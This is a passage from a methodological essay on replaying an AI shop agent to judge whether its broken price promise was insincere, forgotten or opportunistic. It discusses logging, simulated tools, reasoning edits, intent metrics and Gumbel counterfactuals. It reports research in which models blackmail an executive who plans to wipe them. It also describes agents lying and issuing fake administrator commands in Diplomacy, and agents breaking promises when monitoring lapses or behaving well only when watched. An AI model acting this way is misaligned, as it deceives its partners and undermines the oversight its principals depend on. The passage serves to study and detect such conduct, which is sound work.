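These items all have to come from the same moment. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save an agent's context and files together each time the model is about to make a decision. To go back, their software loads the earlier messages and tool results from the log, without generating or running them again. They built it to help agents recover from mistakes, so it also gives the restored agent a summary of the failed attempt. A tester has to leave that summary out, because the toner agent did not know on 1 March how the month would end. The software restores only the agent's working folder, and cannot undo a network request or a call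 to an outside service.

Logs can be wrong. In the 2,957 runs that Khatchadourian analysed, the logs for one provider gave the temperature as zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. The tester should therefore save the request as the software sent it. In the same records, the software had rewritten the logs of the cases an investigator would most want to read, those where the agent's decision varied between runs, and had left their lists of tool results empty.

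Privacy measures can also alter the record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that removes secrets and personal data before it stores a run. This is sensible for a log that many people can read, but an agent replayed from that log may see a placeholder instead of its partner's name, so its context differs from the original. A tester may need a complete copy with restricted access.

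The tester can check the record before spending money on live replays, which call the model again. To do this, the tester feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back through the software up to the commitment point and confirms that the prices, stock and notes match the log. *PACE* (2026), a system for restricting what agents can do with their tools, includes this kind of replay and lists the versions of the model, software and data behind each run. It treats live replay as a separate, non-deterministic procedure. Only live replay can produce a break rate, because an agent running on stored outputs repeats its old decisions.

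### Is the record good enough?

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a metric of reconstructability, which scores how much of an agent's decision someone could reconstruct from the saved evidence. One part of it asks whether a counterfactual replay would be possible, and sets six preconditions:

1. the record identifies the exact model version
2. it contains the full input, the tool definitions and any relevant memory or policy
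3. it gives the random seed or sampling settings, or acknowledges how far runs may vary
4. it specifies what any monitor of the agent could see
5. it contains the permissions and policies in force
6. it describes the environment and the tools' effects well enough to recreate them

The design calls for a verdict of possible, degraded or impossible, with a list of what is missing. It scores only whether a replay is possible, and Solozobov ran none. A promise test needs the monitor's view mainly when the tester suspects that oversight affected the agent's behaviour. The test also needs the state of the other agents, which is not a separate item on the list.

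None of the six records that Solozobov reports on met the preconditions. The three real records didn't identify the exact model version, which is a practical warning to anyone who keeps logs. The overall result is less informative because no record could have passed in full. The released software checks only the model version, a reference back to the run, and notes on policy and replay, and it never gives those notes more than half credit.

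Solozobov's conclusion that a replay is not well-defined when its preconditions fail is too strict for a promise test. A tester who lacks the partner's memory can use a simulated partner instead, provided the tester discloses the substitution and tries more than one version. If the gap in break rates persists across the simulated partners, the missing memory probably matters little.

### Run the tools without real effects

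A dry run is the simplest way to keep a replay from affecting real suppliers and prices. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses dry runs to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents. The software restores a snapshot, supplies saved tool results, and records the action the model proposes without carrying it out. A dry run can show whether the toner agent cuts its price when given the same information it had on 15 March, but it can't cover the two weeks before that, because the agent would need to see the results of its own actions.

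Saved tool results work in a longer replay only as long as the agent keeps making the same tool calls. Chawla and Koul's tool can run some steps live and take the others from the record, answering the third call to a tool with the third saved result. It stops if the number of calls differs from the original run, as it would if a toner agent checked its stock one extra time. Even if the number of calls matched, the saved stock figure would be wrong if the agent had bought 50 more cartridges in the replay. Chawla and Koul built the tool to test changes in software, and their six test cases used scripted stand-ins for the model, so they don't show how long a live model would keep making the same calls.

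For the toner case, a small simulation of the shop is better. It starts from the database of 1 March, applies the agent's purchases and price changes, moves the date forward and delivers outside messages on schedule. Khatchadourian points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for requests with no saved answer, and that the tester should reset the simulated state between attempts. The rule should be the same in every condition, so that a failed web search can't explain a difference in break rates.

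The simulated tools should have the same names and descriptions as the real ones. The tester should also cut off the replay's access to the outside network, since any call the developers forgot to replace would otherwise run for real.

### When the reasoning or the model is unavailable

Developers may withhold a model's private reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page for users of Amazon's cloud service, explains that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. A tester can't search the encrypted copy for a plan to undercut, but it is still worth saving because the software can send it back unchanged to restore the model's earlier reasoning with the rest of the context.

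Replays that change only later events should work, but edits to earlier text are riskier. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* documentation describes an interface that drops a block of reasoning if the instructions, tools or messages before it have changed, and reports the omission with its response. Anthropic introduced this to hinder distillation, the training of other models on Claude's outputs, but it also means that a replay with edited earlier text can run without some of the original reasoning.

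Suppose a tester deletes a supplier's February newsletter to find out whether it influenced the promise. This may also remove all the reasoning the model wrote between the newsletter and the promise, and losing either the newsletter or the reasoning could change what the model does. The tester can remove the same reasoning from the comparison runs, so that only the newsletter differs. If the tester adds information instead, putting it at the end of the context avoids this problem. In both cases, the tester should log the reported omissions and set aside any replay that unexpectedly lost reasoning.

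Sometimes the missing reasoning makes no difference. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that software may leave out reasoning from earlier turns, except when the model is using tools with reasoning. If the shop's software discarded the reasoning of 1 March before the price cut, the original agent did not have it on 15 March, and the replay should discard it at the same point. If the original agent still had that reasoning but the record lacks it, low break rates cannot clear the agent, because the lost text may have contained the plan. A low break rate in the repeat condition would be a reason to suspect that it did.

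Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can replay it only if its parameters were public and someone kept a copy. A successor given the same context is a different agent, and may be unable to read the old agent's encrypted reasoning. How often the successor breaks the promise can show whether the situation leads a similar model to undercut, but not what the first agent intended. An owner who expects a dispute should therefore have the replays run while the model is still available. Once it is unavailable, a tester has only the log, and can search it for the evidence that courts use, such as whether the agent did anything to prepare for selling at $40.

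## Choosing which later circumstances to hold fixed and which to change

A tester with a good record can return the toner agent to 1 March as often as the budget allows. The tester then decides what the agent will find in its inbox and sales figures for the rest of the month. Each set of decisions is a condition, and the tester learns about the breach by comparing conditions that differ in one respect.

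### What happened, and what the agent expected

The break rate in the repeat condition shows whether the logged breach was typical of this agent under the actual events. The tester compares the other conditions with this one, so all of them should use the same simulated shop and partner.

Even in the repeat condition, a replay soon departs from the log. The agent may answer a customer it ignored the first time, or raise its price to $44 and sell less. The tester can therefore copy from the log only events the agent could not have influenced, such as a supplier's offer to all its customers. The simulation has to produce daily sales and the partner's replies. To check the simulation, the tester can feed it the original agent's logged actions and see whether it produces roughly the original sales and replies.

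The uneventful condition takes more thought, because the agent expected ordinary business to continue. Two weeks without a customer or an email would be alarming news. The agent's context on 1 March is the best guide to an ordinary month. If it sold three to nine cartridges a day in February, it should sell about as many in the simulated March, and a supplier who wrote every Friday about delivery times should keep doing so. The partner's order belongs in this condition too, since the agent made its promise to get that order. Simulating several ordinary months makes the result less dependent on the details of any one.

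Both conditions should also give the agent the same number of chances to change its price. An agent that runs 40 times in the repeat condition and 15 times in the uneventful one will probably undercut less often in the second, whatever it intended.

### Changing one event at a time

A gap between these two conditions shows that something after the promise mattered, but doesn't identify it. The toner agent learned of both a discount and slow sales before it cut the price. These two events can be combined in four ways, and the hypothetical rates of promise-breaking below show why a tester should run all four.

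| What the agent learns after promising | Break rate if it takes both events | Break rate if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Discount and slow sales | 80% | 80% |
| Discount only | 15% | 78% |
| Slow sales only | 10% | 76% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, removing either the discount or the slow sales alone barely changes the break rate. The last row shows that a tester who removed only one event at a time would be wrong to conclude that the agent was going to undercut anyway.

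The number of combinations doubles with each event, so ten events would need 1,024 conditions. A tester can instead remove events in groups, such as everything from suppliers or everything about sales, and split up only the groups whose removal changes the result. Adding single events to an ordinary month also shows which of them would have been enough alone to change it.

Replacing an event is often better than removing it. Suppose the supplier's email offers 2 per cent off instead of 20 but is otherwise identical. The agent then has the same occasion to think about toner prices in both conditions. If it undercuts just as often after the smaller offer, the money probably wasn't the reason. The email may have led the agent to reconsider its prices, as any other message about toner might have done.

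### Giving the agent the news before it promises

The tester can also restore the agent to a point just before the promise, with the discount offer already in its inbox. If the agent now declines to promise $40, or promises $35 instead, this fits an honest change of mind, in which the agent would not have promised $40 if it had known about the discount.

If the agent promises $40 anyway and then undercuts, the discount can't have surprised it, so the promise in these replays looks insincere, or at least careless. That raises suspicion about the original promise but doesn't prove it was insincere, because the agent didn't have the offer on 1 March. An agent that lies when it has a cheap supplier might still be sincere when it has none.

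Sometimes the agent already has the discount offer when it promises to hold its price, and then keeps the promise. It may have taken the discount into account when it promised, or it may keep promises better when no new temptation comes up later. The tester should check the month's other events before deciding that the discount was irrelevant.

An insincere agent might stop promising as well, if it thinks its partner has heard about the discount and won't believe the promise. The tester can reduce this problem by making clear that the supplier wrote only to this shop. The tester should also adjust the offer's closing date so that the agent can still accept it in mid-March, and make sure that the same offer does not arrive again on its original date.

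### Deleting the promise, and reminding the agent of it

An agent may hold its price at $40 because that is the most profitable price, not because it promised to. To find out, the tester deletes the promise, the partner's thanks, and any notes or reasoning about the promise, then counts how often the agent sells below $40. The partner still orders 200 cartridges, but for another reason, such as a large order from a school.

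If the agent sells below $40 in 80 per cent of repeat replays with the promise and 97 per cent without it, the promise made it slightly less likely to do so. If both rates are 80 per cent, the promise made no difference once the discount arrived. If both rates are 5 per cent in an ordinary month, the agent was going to hold its price anyway, so its good record there is only weak evidence that it keeps promises when it has a reason to break them.

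A promise can be sincere even if it has no effect on what the agent later does. Someone who already plans to stay home on Friday, and promises to do so, intends to keep the promise even though they would have stayed home without it. Deleting the promise therefore shows whether it influenced the agent's later conduct, not whether the agent meant it.

To test whether the agent forgot its promise, the tester puts the promise back into the agent's context, for example on the morning of 15 March. Restoring the original message without comment is safer than adding a new instruction from the owner. A message such as "Remember what you promised!" also suggests that somebody is watching, and a scheming agent could behave well for that reason. In other replays, the tester can add an equally long reminder of something irrelevant, such as the shop's returns policy, to check that the interruption alone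 doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

### Reading the pattern of break rates

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High in the repeat condition, low in the uneventful one | The breach depended on later circumstances | Honest change of mind, opportunism, or an unstated condition the agent had in mind from the start |
| High in both, and a reminder changes nothing | Insincerity, or a stable tendency to reconsider without news | Whether the agent had thought about March prices when it promised |
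| High in both, and a reminder lowers the rate sharply | Forgetting | Whether the agent took the reminder as a sign of monitoring |
| High in both, and as high with the promise deleted | The promise had no weight | Insincerity, forgetting, or no ability to keep it |
| Low in both | The logged breach was a rare outcome | Whether the record or the simulation lacks whatever caused it |
| Low in the repeat condition, high in the uneventful one | Something in the real events restrained the agent | Whether the simulated month contains a temptation by accident |
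| No single removal matters, but removing all the news does | Several events were each enough | Which of them the original agent acted on |
| With the news in hand first, the agent stops promising | It takes account of whether it can keep its word | Whether it only feared that its partner would not believe it |
| With the news in hand first, it promises and still undercuts | Willingness to promise insincerely in that situation | Whether it was also insincere on 1 March, without the news |
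| Middling, and shifting with small changes of wording | No settled plan | Whether the tester's edits are causing the instability |

More than one row can apply to the same agent. For example, an agent might undercut in 80 per cent of repeat replays, 40 per cent of uneventful ones and 15 per cent of uneventful ones with a reminder. Forgetting then explains a good part of the breaches in the uneventful replays, and the news explains why the rate is higher in the repeat replays.

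### The kind of news also matters

An agent that breaks a promise only when it gets new information may still be acting opportunistically. The news may have given it a reason to change its plans, or the agent may have been waiting for a chance to break the promise. The tester can investigate this by varying the kind of news across replays.

| Kind of news | Example | If the agent often undercuts after it |
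|---|---|---|
| Keeping the promise has become costly | The landlord wants the rent early and the shop is short of cash | It was responding to hardship |
| Breaking the promise has become more profitable | The supplier offers a discount | It gave up the promise for a gain |
| Breaking the promise has become safer | The partner's price-monitoring tool is down until April | It was probably held back by the risk of discovery |
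| The promise seems to have lost its purpose | The partner has sold all 200 cartridges | It may think nobody relies on the promise any more |

News about the monitoring tool is the most revealing change. It doesn't affect the price of toner or the shop's finances, and the agent could hardly give it to its partner as an excuse. An agent that holds its price after a cash shortage but undercuts when nobody is checking is an opportunist, even if its break rate in an ordinary month is close to zero.

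To compare hardship with gain fairly, the tester should make them worth about the same, say $300 to the shop in each case. Ayres and Klass are more lenient towards promisors who suffer bad luck than towards those who receive a better offer, which is a reason to report the two break rates separately. Varying the amount also helps, because an agent that undercuts for an extra $5 had at most a weak intention to keep its promise, while one that holds out until the gain reaches $2,000 took the promise seriously for most purposes.

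How the agent treats its partner is also evidence. It may write to explain the problem, ask to be released or offer to take back some of the stock in some replays, and cut the price at midnight without telling the partner in others. Both are breaches if the partner hasn't agreed, so the tester should count them separately instead of recording only whether the agent broke its promise.

An agent that breaks a promise opportunistically may still have made it sincerely. It might honestly intend to hold its price and then give in to temptation, which is a change of mind for a bad reason. As with other unstated conditions, break rates alone may not distinguish this agent from one that planned from the start to keep its word only while its partner was watching.

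### Editing a history so that it still makes sense

After an event is removed from the agent's history, later items can still refer to it. Suppose the supplier's offer arrived on 10 March, and on 12 March the owner wrote, "Did you see the discount? Order 50 if you need them." If the tester deletes only the offer, the agent still learns about the discount and may also start looking for a missing email. The tester should search everything that reached the agent after the deleted event, including easily missed items such as invoices, stock deliveries and calendar entries, and rewrite or remove each item that depends on it.

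Other agents may have reacted to the event too. If the supplier made the same offer to the partner, the partner may have lowered its own toner price on 13 March, and the toner agent may have been responding to that. The tester can withdraw the offer only from the toner agent's shop, to test whether the agent's own discount mattered, or cancel the supplier's sale entirely, to test whether the sale mattered either directly or through other agents. If the tester cancels the sale, the tester must also remove the partner's price cut, unless the partner would have made it anyway. A tester who has the partner's saved state can run the partner live in both conditions and let it decide whether to cut its price.

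Edits can change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their content. To check for this, the tester can make a harmless edit of similar size in the repeat condition, such as paraphrasing the discount offer or deleting an unrelated email. If that edit moves the rate of broken promises from 80 per cent to 60, the tester can't attribute a similar change in another condition to the missing discount.

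Text that the agent wrote itself raises a further difficulty. A tester could write a thought about the partner's losses into the agent's reasoning on 15 March to see whether the agent would then have held its price. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such handwritten edits work. They gave language models a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some of the models' written reasoning led to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics, and let the models continue.

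The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand, took some from another model's reasoning, and took others from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the fourth kind, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of the edit and kept those with the intended meaning. The first three kinds mostly changed the rate of blackmail very little. The fourth kind had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely.

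| How the model reacted just after the inserted sentence (blackmail scenario) | Handwritten | Sampled on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Acknowledged it but kept to the plan | 10.7% | 21.1% |
| Changed the plan | 64.7% | 67.4% |

The model's immediate reactions to handwritten and sampled sentences differ much less than the final outcomes do, so a handwritten thought may seem to have worked for a sentence or two before the model returns to its earlier course. Sampled sentences may work better partly because they are more relevant. "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea the model has just written down, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could be inserted anywhere. The result also depends on the task. In mathematics problems, the models ignored 9.2 per cent of handwritten insertions and 32.3 per cent of sampled ones, perhaps because a correction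 to a calculation depends less on context.

For the toner agent, this suggests sampling the 15 March reasoning until the agent itself raises the question of its partner's losses, then continuing from there. The tester should report how often the agent raised it. If it did so in two of 500 samples, the replays that follow show how the agent would behave in a state it almost never reaches.

A supplier's email is different because the agent doesn't write it. It has to be one that this supplier might plausibly send. Macar and colleagues edited only the models' reasoning, so their results don't show how much harm a clumsily written email would do.

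Macar and colleagues also found that models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out before measuring its effect. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no influence on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. With only a single deletion, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important. A tester who removes "undercut once they've ordered" from the toner agent's notes should therefore search the replays for the same plan in new words.

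The other reason is that deleted information can remain in what the model wrote after reading it. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Then they removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model finish 100 times. The model tended to give the wrong answer more often when they kept more of the old reasoning.

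A replay that starts after the deleted event may still carry that event's influence. If a tester removes the discount offer of 10 March but starts the replay on 14 March, the reasoning and notes the agent wrote in those four days may still push it towards a price cut, even if they never mention a discount. Starting the replay before the event avoids this, because the agent then writes everything after it afresh. A replay from the commitment point already does this for later events, but changing something the agent read before the commitment, in February for example, requires an earlier start.

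### Replaying single decisions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over pre-World War I Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate and then submit their orders at the same time, so a player learns too late that an ally was lying. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play.

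To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues had four models play France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises broken. The paper reports overall rates only for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2. The other two were calculated by weighting each model's rate for each type of promise by how often it made that type. The same calculation comes within one percentage point of the two published rates.

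| Model | All promises | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | about 44% | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | about 46% | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how promises restrict their strategy and break the most restrictive ones, but the models may have broken some promises through incompetence. An army can keep a promise of neutrality by staying where it is, and with the original prompts Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time. A promise of support requires one particular order in the correct notation. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders, and an earlier version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) notes that support orders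 were rare and frequently invalid. The second copy of GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a breach, so a model that tried to give support and failed could be recorded as breaking its promise.

The judging adds more uncertainty. In a check of 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o at different temperatures agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Because all three runs used the same model, they could also agree on the same mistake.

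The software includes a tool called Critical State Analysis that could help to separate betrayal from error. A researcher restores one phase of a game and replays it 30 to 120 times with some change. This uses about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need, and 120 replays can cost less than $10. Duffy and colleagues used it to study prompts and persuasion, but did not replay the broken promises.

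In their persuasion experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by one of six methods, and ran the negotiations 20 times for each. Lies won over another power 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command did so 31 per cent of the time. The position and the opponents were the same throughout, so the difference probably comes from the method.

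To test a promise, a researcher could restore the game just after France promises not to attack Italy, keep the other powers' messages as they were, and have the model write its orders 100 times. The researcher would then run another 100 replays with only the promise removed from the record. If France attacks Italy equally often in both sets, the promise had no effect on whether it attacked. The model would have little opportunity for an honest change of mind, because only the remaining messages of that turn come between the promise and the orders.

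Deleting history can also change how well an agent performs, not only what it knows. In a test of prompts with the tool, described in the 2025 version, removing the record of earlier orders made the model's new orders succeed more often, apparently because the old ones had influenced it. This is another reason to include a harmless deletion for comparison.

### Adding scenarios until the evidence is good enough

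One set of events may reveal little about an agent because it left the agent little choice. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, deal with this in a method for examining an agent after it has caused harm. Their method compares the agent with the best and worst that it could have done. Let P_max be the highest probability of the harmful outcome that any reasonable way of acting would produce, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability given how this agent acts. Then

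agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient near 1 means the agent acts almost as if it were trying to bring about the outcome, and a quotient near 0 means it acts almost as if it were trying to avoid it. If agency is low, the outcome hardly depended on the agent, so the quotient is poor evidence. When combining several moments, the method gives more weight to those where the agent had more influence.

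The toner agent can always cut its price and never has to, so P_max is 1, P_min is 0, and the intention quotient is the break rate. The formula is more useful for promises that depend on luck. Suppose an agent promises delivery by Friday, using a courier that is late 30 per cent of the time even when the agent does everything right. If the agent does nothing, the parcel will certainly be late. An agent whose parcels are late in 44 per cent of replays has a quotient of (0.44 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 0.2. The agent is a little careless, but its conduct is much closer to trying to deliver than to trying not to.

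Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They required agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as evidence of intent, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The original accident gave a quotient of 0.73 but agency of only 0.18, because the car could have done little to change the outcome. So the method added variations in batches of five, changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, agency reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which counted as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

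They ran two other cars through the same accident. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which was evidence against intent. The other still had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, the limit they had set, so the test gave no verdict. More scenarios would probably not have helped, since that car's behaviour lay between the thresholds. A promise test should also be able to end without a verdict, particularly for an agent with no settled plan.

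A tester can borrow the thresholds and the idea of looking for situations with a real choice, but not the whole method. The method needs a complete mathematical model of the environment, which nobody has for a shop full of language-model agents. It also leaves out what the agent believed, which is one reason Cano Córdoba and colleagues give for claiming only incomplete evidence of intent. Finally, each of their varied scenarios must end in the collision, but replays of a promise must be free to end with the promise kept, because the tester is counting how often that happens.

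Adding scenarios until a threshold is crossed can also end the test early by chance when the results are noisy. The tester should decide on the scenarios, the thresholds and the maximum number of scenarios before starting. How many replays each condition needs is a statistical question. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that the thresholds can follow the standard of proof, which is higher for a criminal conviction than for most civil disputes.

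His thesis also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its intention quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still possible and not yet certain. A tester could look for that moment in the toner agent's case by starting replays on several dates. Each replay would keep the real events up to its start date and continue with an ordinary rest of the month. If the break rate were 5 per cent in replays from 1 March, 6 per cent from 9 March and 70 per cent from 11 March, the agent would have become likely to undercut between 9 and 11 March, when the discount offer arrived. If the rate were already 70 per cent from 1 March, the offer would have come too late to explain it.

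## Randomness: repeated sampling, true counterfactuals and the number of runs

Suppose the toner agent undercuts in 70 of 100 repeat replays, and in 40 of 100 replays with the supplier's discount removed. Without the discount, this agent breaks its promise about 40 per cent of the time. The first agent's owner may instead want to know whether the breach on 15 March would have happened without the discount. The probability of that need not be 40 per cent, because the logged run ended in a breach, which is evidence about the random draws behind it, and a fresh replay discards those draws.

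Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, explain the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association means noticing patterns without changing anything. Intervention means changing something and observing what follows, as a tester does when resampling (generating fresh continuations from an edited history). A counterfactual, in Pearl's sense, is how one particular run would have ended if one thing in its past had been different and its random noise had stayed the same.

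*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random noise, it may thank the user for asking. If it continues with the noise from the original run, it says that purple is the colour of lavender.

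The break rate is usually more useful for judging sincerity, because the agent's state on 1 March made some later actions more likely than others but didn't contain the random draws of 15 March. The question about the single run matters more when the owners argue over what caused the partner's loss.

### Why a single run needs a model

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a simple computer game with two identical rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. One of the rooms' two gates opens at random, and an unknown agent goes through it and takes the red reward. They ask whether the agent would also have taken red if the other gate had opened.

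An analyst with access to the agent and the game could reset both, open the other gate and watch what the agent did. Déletang and colleagues assumed that the analyst had only a single observation. They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, and gave the unknown agent an equal chance of being either type. Once it had taken a red reward, the probability that it was the red-collecting type rose to 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red behind the other gate was 0.992.

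The second figure depends on the assumption about types. An agent that picks a colour at random every time could also have taken the red reward, but behind the other gate it would have done so only half the time. Déletang and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual claim about an agent that can't be rerun is meaningful only with a suitable population of similar agents for comparison. They concede that nobody can check such claims by experiment.

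The toner tester is better off because restoring the agent also restores its lasting traits, though not the random draws from the original run. In Déletang and colleagues' simulator, all chance in both agent and environment comes from a random seed, a number that fixes every later draw, so an analyst can change one event and keep the draws the same. For a language model, even a saved seed may not be enough. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if an edit changes the length of the text, later draws no longer line up with the same steps, so their software stores the state of the random number generator at each step. If nobody saved the seed or the generator states, the tester has to infer the draws from what the agent wrote, which requires a model of how the draws determined the words.

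### The Gumbel-max method

Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues independently chose the same model. It describes how software picks each token, meaning a word or piece of a word:

1. The language model gives every possible next token a score, which is higher for likelier tokens.
2. The software draws a separate random number for each token and adds it to that token's score.
3. The token with the highest total becomes the next piece of text.

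The next token is the v that maximises score(v) + noise(v), where the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). This picks each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. The context determines the scores and all the randomness is in the noise, so a tester can change either one while keeping the other fixed.

Ravfogel and colleagues also show how to recover noise that could have produced an existing text. For each token in the text, the tester draws the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The tester then draws a total for every other token in the vocabulary, on the condition that it is lower than the winning total. Subtracting the scores from the totals leaves the noise. The tester edits the context, has the model compute new scores, adds the recovered noise and again picks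 the highest total. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the tester repeats the procedure to get a range of possible endings with a probability for each.

Suppose the toner agent's decision depended on one token, with a 0.7 probability of undercutting when it had the discount and 0.4 when it didn't. The logarithms of these probabilities can serve as scores. The table shows the calculation for one draw of the noise.

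| | Undercut | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the discount | log 0.7 = −0.36 | log 0.3 = −1.20 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Total | **0.14** | −0.20 |
| Score without the discount | log 0.4 = −0.92 | log 0.6 = −0.51 |
| Same noise | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Total | −0.42 | **0.49** |

With this noise, the agent undercuts if it has the discount and holds if it doesn't. In general, it undercuts when the noise for undercutting minus the noise for holding is above −0.85 with the discount, or above 0.41 without it. Any draw above 0.41 is also above −0.85, so the 40 per cent of draws that lead to a breach without the discount are all among the 70 per cent that lead to one with it. Given that the logged run ended in a breach, the probability that it would have done so without the discount is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from resampling.

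If the logged run had instead kept the promise, the probability of a breach without the discount would be zero. Averaging over both kinds of run gives 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 0%, which is again 40%. The two methods therefore give the same overall breach rate without the discount and differ only in their results for individual runs.

### How much the answer depends on the model

A wheel with 100 numbers could produce the same break rates. With the discount, the agent undercuts if the wheel stops on 1 to 70. Without it, the agent undercuts on 40 of the numbers, but the break rate doesn't determine which 40. If they are 1 to 40, all lie within the original 70 and the answer is again 57 per cent. If they are 61 to 100, only ten do, and the answer is 10 / 70, or 14 per cent. Both cases give the same break rates, so replays with fresh noise can't distinguish them, however many are run.

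Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two models of the sampling process can agree about the result of every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. They prefer Gumbel noise partly because it has counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can change the outcome only if it multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the old outcome's. This seems reasonable for a price cut, but Chatzi and colleagues cite later work arguing that stability is not appropriate for every application. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), which uses recovered noise to write improved versions of student essays, likewise describes the Gumbel model as a modelling choice rather than a discovered structure.

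A tester can avoid the choice by reporting the whole range. Let r be the break rate in the repeat condition and u the break rate without the news. If a run ends in a breach, the probability that it would also have done so without the news is at least (r + u − 1) / r, or zero if that is negative. It is at most u / r, or 1 if u is larger than r.

| Break rate with the news | Break rate without it | Lowest possible answer | Highest possible answer |
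|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 40% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| 80% | 78% | 72.5% | 97.5% |

The logged breach almost certainly depended on the news in the top row, whatever the sampling process, but probably didn't in the bottom row. The choice of model matters most for middling rates, where a tester who reports only the 57 per cent is presenting the top of the range as a measurement.

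### What happens when the texts diverge

The price cut of 15 March came after several hundred steps and many thousands of tokens. Over a run that long, reusing the noise token by token soon stops making sense, because the recovered noise is tied to positions in the text. Suppose the 9,000th token of the original run was the "36" in the new price, and the noise at that position made "36" more likely. In the edited run, the agent writes a longer email on 3 March, and by its 9,000th token it is filling in a delivery address. The old noise now makes 36 a more likely house number, and the noise applied to the new pricing decision comes from an unrelated part of the original run.

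A small edit can change the text that follows it even when the noise is reused. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything that matters to her. They then changed her name to Maeve and reused the noise. The new story began with the same words, but Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Across 4,000 edits to answers from two models, the text after the edit stayed closer to the original with the old noise than with new noise, but it still changed. Ravfogel and colleagues saw something similar after altering a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. A sentence about the museum's founding in Paris in 1308 became one about its founding by a pope in Rome in 1108.

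Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that token noise is the wrong thing to preserve for agents, even before the texts diverge. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, which shifts the prediction towards facing the lion even though hiding from the bear suggests caution.

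Their method preserves the meaning of the action instead. The analyst chooses a set of categories, such as cautious and courageous, and then:

1. works out which values of the noise acting on the category would have produced the category observed
2. applies this noise in the changed situation, which gives a probability for each category there
3. picks an action in the changed situation, favouring those that fit the category and that the agent was likely to take anyway.

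The method needs only samples from the model, whereas recovering token noise requires the scores of all tokens, which companies that sell access to a model may not reveal. For a promise, the categories could be keeping it, breaking it after warning the partner, and breaking it silently. If the tester uses only "kept" and "broken" and adds Gumbel noise to the choice between them, the 70 and 40 per cent rates again give 57 per cent. This calculation needs only the two counts, and the range in the previous table still applies.

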